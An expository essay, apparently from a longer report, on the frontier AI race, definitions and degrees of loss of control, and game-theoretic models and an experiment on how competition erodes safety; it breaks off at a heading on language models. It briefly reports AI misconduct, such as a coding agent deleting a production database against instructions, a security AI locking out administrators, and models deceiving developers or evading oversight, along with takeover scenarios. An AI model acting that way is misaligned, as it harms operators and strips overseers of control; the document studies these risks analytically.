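# The race to advanced AI, the risk of losing control, and how far a lab can steer what follows

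## The AI race and what losing control means

A small number of companies in the United States and China are competing to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most work. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier AI, and the companies that build them are called frontier labs, or simply labs. Superintelligence, a more distant prospect, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, trace the idea to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who in 1965 described a machine that would design better machines, which would in turn design better ones. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

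### The competitors

The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its lab Google DeepMind) and Meta hold the top places, and which of them is ahead depends on the test. On Arena, a website where people vote on answers without seeing which model wrote them, versions of Google's Gemini 4 took the first three places in the week of 16 November 2026, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These votes measure what people like rather than what a model can do. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on these tasks, though they found it weak at software engineering.

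| Lab | Country | Main model, November 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | First on the SemiAnalysis test |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 4 | First on Arena |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder | 4th on Arena |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th on Arena |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 22nd on Arena |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 26th on Arena |
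| Zhipu | China | GLM 5.3 | 30th on Arena |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | On Arena's separate lists for web development and agents |

Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two companies. Each company is worth roughly $1.2 trillion and has promised to spend at least $750 billion on computing power.

It is harder to say how far the Chinese labs trail, because the gap depends on what is measured. In everyday use it looks small. Kimi K3 stood 39 points below the leader on Arena, which by the usual formula means voters would prefer the leader in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons. Caixin Global (2026) reported a similarly thin margin of 2.7% from Stanford's yearly AI Index. Measured in time, the gap looks wider. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come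 from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average and never less than four. The gap was wider still in cyberattack skill, one of the abilities that worry governments most. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests that the British and American governments ran in July. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

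Some labs publish their models' parameters. Anyone can then run or alter these open-weight models, and the labs cannot recall them. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

The two governments compete as well, mostly through these companies. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese advances as putting pressure on American labs and leaving Washington's AI policy at a crossroads. Washington also restricts American labs. It placed Claude Fable 5 under export controls in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the model, according to *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026). Labs can also lose their lead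 if rivals exploit their models. *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* (Goldstein) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with Claude.

### Racing

A lab is racing when it develops AI faster than it otherwise would because a rival might get there first. A lab that releases a model every few months because customers pay for it, and would do so even without rivals, is moving fast but not racing. The two look alike from outside, but the difference matters because only the speed that comes from fear of a rival would disappear if the rivals slowed down too.

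In March 2023, thousands of scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter, which Goldstein quotes, describing the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" and asking for a six-month moratorium on advanced models. Further calls for a slowdown followed in 2026.

### Alignment and control

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A system that does not is misaligned. Researchers cannot yet tell what coherent goals, if any, today's models have, so most use a narrower definition, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Its weakness is that a model can behave well wherever someone has checked and badly elsewhere.

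Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may too, if its developers watch it closely enough and limit what it can access. A misaligned system therefore escapes control only if both its training and the safeguards around it fail.

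Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems. It comes in degrees, and published definitions differ mainly in how severe it must be to count. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that covers an agent that cheats on a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, uses a much stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This includes cases where recovery is possible but slow and expensive, which the 2025 edition left unclear by requiring "no clear path to regaining control".

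### Three degrees of loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (November 2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research propose a scale that sorts events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Interrupting the harm involves both keeping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set off.

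Deviation is the mildest degree of losing control. It causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. One example is a coding agent that deleted a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing.

Bounded loss of control causes great damage, but people can contain it with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. In a scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, a security AI locks human administrators out of critical systems, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically before people manage to take the systems offline.

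Loss of control in the strict sense is permanent and affects everyone. The clearest case is human extinction, which happens in one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*.

The scale is based on twelve scenarios. Stix and colleagues read 130 works and looked for passages that explained in some detail how an AI system would bring about an outcome. Forty of these passages fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, but only twelve described the outcome in enough detail for the researchers to estimate its cost in dollars. Eight of the twelve were in the bounded range, four were in the strict range, and none counted as deviation.

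The placing is rough, as they acknowledge. They had no separate measure of persistence, so they entered the same dollar figure for both severity and persistence, and what looks like a chart with two dimensions holds one measurement. The figures themselves are guesses of very uneven quality:

- All four extinction scenarios cost $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that values each life at $50,000.
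- The security AI costs $13.3 trillion. That is the midpoint of a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, which they reached by imagining that Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria had struck the whole United States.
- An email assistant that slowly makes people distrust one another costs $6.32 billion a year, on the assumption that one more American adult in a hundred develops an anxiety disorder.

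The boundaries are no firmer. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. The researchers took a 2011 American assessment's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event, $1 billion in losses, and adjusted it for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes and floods. The bounded range above the line is so wide that it includes both the theft of $3 billion and a pandemic that kills a quarter of humanity.

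Stix and colleagues conclude from the empty lowest range that deviation is not loss of control. The sample is not enough to support this, because people who write scenarios choose dramatic ones, while small failures turn up in news stories and incident reports. Deviation is better treated as the bottom of the scale, with the word "loss" kept for what lies above it. The three names help describe how bad an event was, but the dollar positions add little.

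Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, define loss of control as the point when a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted results. Money plays no part in this definition, so it can classify an event differently from Apollo's scale. If the coding agent had destroyed the only copy of a small firm's records, the operator could not have undone it. That would arguably be a loss of control under the institute's definition, but it would remain a deviation on Apollo's scale. A costly failure that engineers reversed within a day could count as a loss of control on Apollo's scale but not under the institute's definition. The institute also provides warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (corrective measures no longer work). Its approach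 suits an operator deciding when to intervene, while Apollo's suits a government deciding which dangers deserve its attention.

People can also lose control gradually, or without any AI being hostile. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which a system sets out to undermine human control, from accidental ones, such as when a society becomes so dependent on AI that it can no longer agree to switch it off. Other writers call the two kinds active and passive. The passive kind is directly linked to racing, because Uuk and colleagues list competitive pressure as one reason people hand important decisions to AI systems.

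Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe cases are. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies and graded the evidence "weakly plausible", which is a rating of its quality, not a probability. Both judgments are based on models older than those in the table above.

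### Misuse and malfunction

Misuse is a different danger from loss of control. Someone who gets a model to help design a pathogen controls the model, and the harm comes from what that person wants. Goldstein groups malicious users and models that deceive their makers under a single "crisis of control", but screening customers, which can help prevent misuse, does nothing about a model that evades its developer.

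An ordinary malfunction, such as inventing a court precedent or writing faulty code, differs from loss of control because the user can discard the answer and the developer can fix the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore treats such failures under reliability. Severe loss of control would require systems that had far greater capabilities and used them to get around oversight.

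Loss of control is defined by the position people end up in, whatever the cause. Stix and colleagues think a malfunction could start it, even without a misaligned goal, if the system had enough access and ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that people might also start it deliberately by releasing a highly autonomous system.

### Influence

A lab's influence on events has three steps. Direct control covers the lab's own decisions, such as how to train a model, who may use it and when to release it. Leverage is the lab's ability to change what others decide, including rivals, customers and governments. The last step is changing the outcome, which a lab can fail to do even with plenty of direct control and leverage.

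Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos shows the difference between a lab's direct control, its leverage over others, and the eventual outcome. In April 2026 the company announced the model and, in Willison's account, called it too dangerous to release because of its hacking ability. Withholding the model was direct control. If the announcement led a government or a rival to change its plans, that was leverage. Whether the world became any safer depends on what everyone else did next, and because open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier, another maker might soon have a comparable model. In that case, the decision may only have given people time to repair software, though that could still be valuable.

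One can test that last step by asking whether the outcome would have differed if the lab had chosen otherwise. An answer has to specify the alternative, because staying out of the race, moving more slowly and refusing one customer would have different effects. It also has to account for how others would have reacted. Nobody can observe the world in which the lab chose differently, so the evidence is always indirect. The test can also mislead when applied to one lab at a time. If two labs are about to release equally dangerous systems, neither would change the outcome by holding back alone, but they would if both held back.

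A lab can change history without steering it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. By that standard, a lab whose work speeds up a rival country's programme is not steering events unless it can reliably move them in the direction it intended.

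A lab that warns about losing control of AI and competes to build it anyway usually believes two things. The first is that labs' fear of their rivals makes loss of control more likely than if the same labs built the same technology without that fear. The second is that a lab in the race can steer what follows, including the economic and geopolitical changes it helps to start.

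## Why competing labs go faster than they would choose together

People who blame rivalry for the pace of AI usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Each of two rivals would prefer that both slow down, but each gains by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both speed up. Those who want their own side to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work, use the same model to argue that holding back only means losing if the other side will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this model because they think racing also endangers the racer and makes the opponent more likely to race.

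Who is right depends on how large the prize is, how much danger speed adds and who bears that danger. Economists and philosophers have tried to work this out by modeling the race as a game, in which each player makes the best choice it can given the others' choices. The game is in equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only its own choice, even if all the players dislike the result.

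### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect these probabilities.

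A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The reduction also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop reducing safety when the expected gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity. It falls as μ grows, because capability then matters more to who wins, and cutting safety helps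 a team less. Once μ reaches en, every team chooses complete safety.

Knowing more about the teams' capabilities raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, the formulas give a 25% chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, 50% when each team knows only its own, and 52% when every team knows all of them. With five teams, the figures are 70%, 75% and 75%.

A team that knows it is weak is unlikely to win unless it takes risks. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to choose a safety level that the runner-up won't try to undercut. If the leader has a safety level of s and a capability lead of Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e), where e measures how much it minds the other team winning. The runner-up stays behind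 only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. A narrow lead therefore leaves almost no room for precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to the results that extra teams and public knowledge of capabilities increase the danger. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others. When enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

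Teams in the model choose a safety level once, and the model doesn't include time. It can explain why rivals skimp on precautions, but not by how many months they hurry.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Gan, models the takeoff period. This is the time from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab in the model owns computing power that doubles every six months. It uses 5% of that power for safety research, chooses a share for research that makes its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest. When the capability research share is 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Better models speed up research, so the second half of the capability gain takes only about three months.

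A capable model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Gan defines the hazard as the monthly rate of catastrophic failure or loss of control. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A year of it at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would otherwise have been.

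A slower lab reaches each level knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months exposed at each level. Gan calls the net effect of arriving one month later the value of a month, V. A value of 1% means the month lowers the hazard, added up over the whole takeoff period, by 0.01. In Gan's main scenario, V is high when labs race and falls as they slow down, because the early months of delay remove the most danger. A lab keeps slowing down until V no longer outweighs what the lab would lose by waiting another month.

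### The hurdle

A racing lab accepts one more month of delay if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle. Its symbols mean the following:

- N is the number of competing labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which reflects how much a lab prefers a payoff now to the same payoff a month later.
- κ measures how much a head start helps. At κ = 0.075, being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Against two level rivals, its chance of winning rises from a third to 55%.
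- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner alone. The labs divide the rest equally, whoever wins.

The formula comes from what a lab would lose by arriving a month later. If three labs are moving at the same pace and one delays by a month, it loses r because every payoff comes a month later. It also loses κ(N−1)π/N of its stake because its chance at the prize falls. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two losses are 0.25% and 2.5%, or 2.75% together.

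A lab that delays also avoids some danger. Each lab accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, so one lab's delay lowers the hazard by V/3. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, so each lab gains V/3 from the delay, for a total of V. The lab that slows down counts only its own gain, so it accepts the month's delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V must be at least 8.25%.

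The two-thirds that the lab ignores are the hazard externality, the part of the danger from its speed that falls on others. A common rule that limits every lab's pace removes this externality. The labs then all arrive at the same time, so none gains or loses a place in the race, and the industry takes all of V into account. The hurdle drops to r, or 0.25% a month, which is one thirty-third of the hurdle when labs race.

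Gan's common rule is the one that would earn the labs the most money. The calculation leaves out losses to everyone else and benefits to customers. The formula therefore captures only a small part of the full hazard externality, which would include the danger to people who own no part of any lab.

### Two, three and four labs

Each additional lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Every lab takes a smaller fraction of the danger into account, and every lab has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize share π falls from 0.6 with two labs to 0.5 with three and 0.43 with four, but not enough to offset these two effects.

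| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect who wins | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
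| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | not applicable | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Under the common rule, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to 69, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%. Research continues even at a 0.06% share of computing power, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months a lab has about 2,900 times its original computing power, and 0.06% of that is more than it started with. That growth depends on investors continuing to pay for hardware through nearly six years of slow progress, which Gan assumes. Governments might be more likely to agree to the version with a deadline, but it leaves an almost even chance of catastrophe.

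Racing in the strict sense is the contest for the prize. The share of the danger it explains depends on whether it is removed before or after the other cause, which is that labs count only a third of the danger their own research adds. If speed no longer affected who won, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs instead counted all the danger they add but still competed, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would close only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger in effect triples every private reason for speed. The average over the two orders, 65%, is a fairer estimate of the contest's share than either figure alone.

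*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite result on the number of competitors. In its model, players choose how few restrictions to place on a technology, and only the most reckless player's choice determines the risk. All players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on the player who most wants to win. If the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe, the risk is highest with two players. With more players, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to change who wins, but it still exposes the player to the full extra risk, because the others' caution doesn't reduce it.

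In Gan's model, each lab adds a separate danger, so when another lab joins, each one takes a smaller part of the total danger into account. When Gan instead holds the danger from each lab fixed as others join, the part of the hurdle that comes from competition peaks at three labs and then declines. Total risk still rises from one lab to five because there are more dangerous projects. So whether mergers would make AI safer depends partly on whether danger adds up across labs or comes from the most reckless one.

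### One lab holding back

One lab slowing down while its rivals remain free to choose their pace reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs drops to the 0.06% share, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Most of it comes from the restrained lab no longer adding its third of the hazard. Even if the other two had not reacted, the probability would have fallen to about 61%.

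With milder restraint, a lab acting alone achieves only a slightly larger share of the gain from a common rule. If it cuts research to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if every lab did the same, so it achieves 30% of the common rule's gain.

Gan shows that when one lab slows a little, its rivals slow too if the prize is large enough compared with the value each lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, where rivals don't react to a small slowdown. A promise by all the labs to slow down would not last, since each could gain by breaking it.

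Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which commits six companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit their pace. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because every lab still gains as much from speed as before. Audits could still reduce the danger if they led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the labs would respond by raising their research share to 75%. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the probability would fall to 4.1%. Even so, the 21-point fall is larger than one lab can achieve by giving up the race almost entirely. Gan does not model how well the audits would work, so the conclusion about the accord covers only speed.

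### Publishing everything at once

Gan's most surprising result is that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, even without that rule, if each published its capability findings immediately. All labs would then work from the same frontier, so a lab that did more research would bring every lab's arrival forward by the same amount and could not get ahead. It would also raise the shared danger in the same proportion as it shortened the wait, so it would weigh all of that danger against its own impatience. Both parts of the racing hurdle would disappear, leaving only r.

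This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information increases the danger. But in their model, teams learn only how close a rival is and the rival keeps its advantage, whereas labs in Gan's model receive the advantage itself.

Labs do not come close to publishing everything immediately. A delay of even a few months gives the publishing lab a head start, which brings back part of the contest. Research that a lab keeps to itself does the same. Releasing an open-weight model also falls short, because it shares a finished product but not necessarily the methods behind the next one. Gan leaves out that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which matters a great deal when American labs fear Chinese ones. The model also does not cover what a malicious user might do with the findings.

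### Where the 75% comes from

The 75% probability of catastrophe is an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 18 months and the three labs, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the numbers as a scenario. Gan also assumed the 50% research share of racing labs, then chose the κ that makes labs settle at that share. The model therefore shows how strongly a head start would have to matter for rational labs to move that fast despite so much danger, but it cannot show that labs race because of the prize.

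Gan repeats the exercise with 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The common rule still lowers the probability, to 3.8%, but the gap is now 21 percentage points instead of 69. At the racing pace, a month of delay is now worth 1.7%, which is 6.9 times the common rule's hurdle instead of 33 times. The contest also accounts for less of the gap, 44% on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

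If the risk from a takeoff at full speed is below about 11.8%, no contest, whatever its strength, can produce the assumed 50% share, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past it. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, though for a broader question. If such figures held for the takeoff itself, labs would move fast even if they did not care who won.

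Delay can also add danger. At the racing pace in the main scenario, arriving a month later removes about 10.8% of hazard through extra safety knowledge and adds about 2.6% through longer exposure. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure. V would then be negative at every pace, and labs would have no reason to slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. One example is a pause in which a dangerous model stays in use and nobody learns to make it safer.

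The balance is closer when takeoff is short. If full speed takes nine months, the same total danger occurs in half the time, and each extra month of exposure carries a 6.4% risk. With κ kept at 0.075, labs then race at the maximum of 95%. The common rule still cuts the probability of catastrophe to 9.8%, because very long delays leave time to learn a great deal.

Gan also has each lab choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff period. The safety share has to be fixed because the payoff doesn't include customers' payments, so a lab free to choose it would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety.

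### What holding back can achieve

Other models' conclusions range from a race that no danger can stop to lasting voluntary restraint. The models differ mainly in how much danger a player is assumed to remove by holding back, both directly and by changing what its rival does. Gan takes a position somewhere in the middle, assuming that holding back removes a third of the danger and that the rival responds modestly.

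Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that holding back removes none of the risk of catastrophe. The paper, first circulated in December 2025, describes two players deciding whether to deploy AGI first. The leader takes most or all of the prize if the system is aligned, and both suffer equally if it is not, so the expected loss from catastrophe cancels out when a player compares leading with following.

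Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned, the player who comes second gets nothing, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. Going first is better than coming second if the AGI is worth more than 1.25, but deploying it is worthwhile in itself only if it is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region", where a rational player deploys at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If each player loses 200 instead, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper limit rises to 51.25.

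The risk of catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model because each player can only deploy or watch its rival deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. The players cannot both wait while safety research continues. This may describe the last days of a race, if each side is sure that the other is about to act, but it cannot show that fear of catastrophe has no effect earlier.

Tan reports a contrary result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND. They found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because the players in the RAND analysis choose before the race has begun.

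The same paper models a motive that labs have expressed. A player that believes its own system is safer has an additional reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. In the example above, suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has a 75% chance. Preventing the rival's deployment is then worth 5% of 100, or 5, which exceeds the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even an AGI with no commercial value. Both players can believe their own system is safer, but at least one must be wrong.

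*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of developing superintelligence first but carries a 15% risk of losing control if it wins. Holding back is far more effective here, because a state that pauses and wins anyway is completely safe.

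Whether states race or pause depends on how bad loss of control is compared with how good a safe victory is. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, the formulas give two thresholds. If loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other does not. In between, each pauses if it trusts the other to do the same and races otherwise. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

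Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would move governments towards a moratorium. But they generously assume that a pause removes all of a state's own risk and still leaves it a chance of winning, whereas a real moratorium would give up most of that chance. The 15% is also an assumption, based on surveys. Still, their result shows that the prisoner's dilemma is not inevitable. If the players fear catastrophe enough, the obstacle becomes mistrust, which inspections and treaties can help reduce.

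*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms choosing between speed and safety, as Armstrong and colleagues did. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning underlies Tan's suicide region, but here the result depends on the number of firms.

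They are more hopeful than Gan about what a single lab can do. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, which takes more than a press release, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In the model, labs also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure on each of them to cut corners.

### Seeing what a rival does

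Rivals in a real race can watch one another and adjust, but the labs in Gan's model cannot. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety improves by itself at a steady rate. In their model, there is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Above that level, the danger grows as the firm gets further ahead of safety.

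Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, endless racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, which is the opposite of Tan's result. The danger depends only on the leading firm, so a leader that slows to match progress in safety makes everyone safe until its rival catches up. When the danger is high enough, that period of safety is worth losing the lead, even if the rival never slows.

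At intermediate levels of danger, firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one example, the leader slows down and lets its rival draw level. If the rival then slows too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with a payoff of 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 had it raced from the start. This small difference is enough to make a rational leader race if it expects its rival to keep racing. The firms can sustain restraint with a threat that if either abandons the safe pace, both will race from then on.

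These results hold only if safety keeps improving and is achievable. If safety is far behind when the game begins, the leader never stops racing, even where restraint would otherwise be possible.

Mutual restraint also depends on each firm knowing what the other is doing. Labs have unreleased models more capable than their public ones, so a firm could speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival noticed. The longer the rival takes to notice, the larger the lead, and at intermediate levels of danger, restraint breaks down if this delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

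*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same economists, assumes that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes only from developing further. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both halt at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, an equilibrium appears in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same equilibrium appears if each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop.

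At intermediate levels of trust, detecting a rival's actions somewhat faster can break an agreement that would have held when neither firm could see much, because each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early makes sense again only once detection becomes fast enough.

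## What experiments and company conduct show about safety under competition

In the formal models, rivals weigh danger against the chance of winning. Experiments can test whether real people do this when something is at stake, and the labs' record gives some idea of what companies do.

### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and told each to act as a company racing for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, whose average age was 28.5.

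In each round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Races lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. They lasted 9.6 rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. Tied players got 50 each.

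Only a winner or a tied player risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of that player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept what they had earned, however unsafely they had played.

These rules reward a little unsafe play even at the highest risk level. If two players in the 90% group both play safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize but runs a 10% risk of losing everything, and so earns about 99 units on average.

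After the first round, players chose the unsafe option 58% of the time on average. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their moves either.

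The rate was 64% in the 10% group. This difference is hard to interpret because the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. Once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the maximum risk had no significant effect.

The finding in the paper's title, that players who lag choose unsafe more often, comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. It agrees with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which weak teams take the risks, but the evidence is thin. In the fullest statistical model, if both players have just played safe and one has a 50% chance of playing unsafe next, being one step further behind raises that chance to about 57%. The result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the model leaves out the player's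 first move. For players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further ahead more likely to play unsafe again.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better. In the same model, an unsafe move by the rival raises the player's chance of playing unsafe from 50% to about 65%. Part of this increase may come from pairs in which both people took more risks from the start. In the preregistered analysis, which allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the increase is only from 50% to 57%. Both this increase (p = 0.057) and the effect of lagging (p = 0.064) fall just short of statistical significance in that analysis.

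### From the game to companies

Because every participant played against a rival, the experiment shows how people behave in a race but not how much of their risk-taking the race caused. An unsafe move paid more in every round, so some players might have chosen it even without a rival.

The game also lacked the hazard externality that accounts for much of the speed in Gan's model, because the danger fell only on the player who created it. People might be more careful when their choices could hurt strangers, or less careful because they would not suffer themselves. The players also knew their exact risk, which no lab does, and they played anonymously for about £2. Labs, by contrast, have boards, regulators and reputations, and they can talk to each other.

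The experimental finding most likely to carry over to companies is the tendency to match a rival, because a company only has to see what its rival is doing and doesn't need to know precisely how great the danger is. If companies behave this way, other labs could copy one lab's visible shortcuts or its visible restraint.

### Language models in the same game

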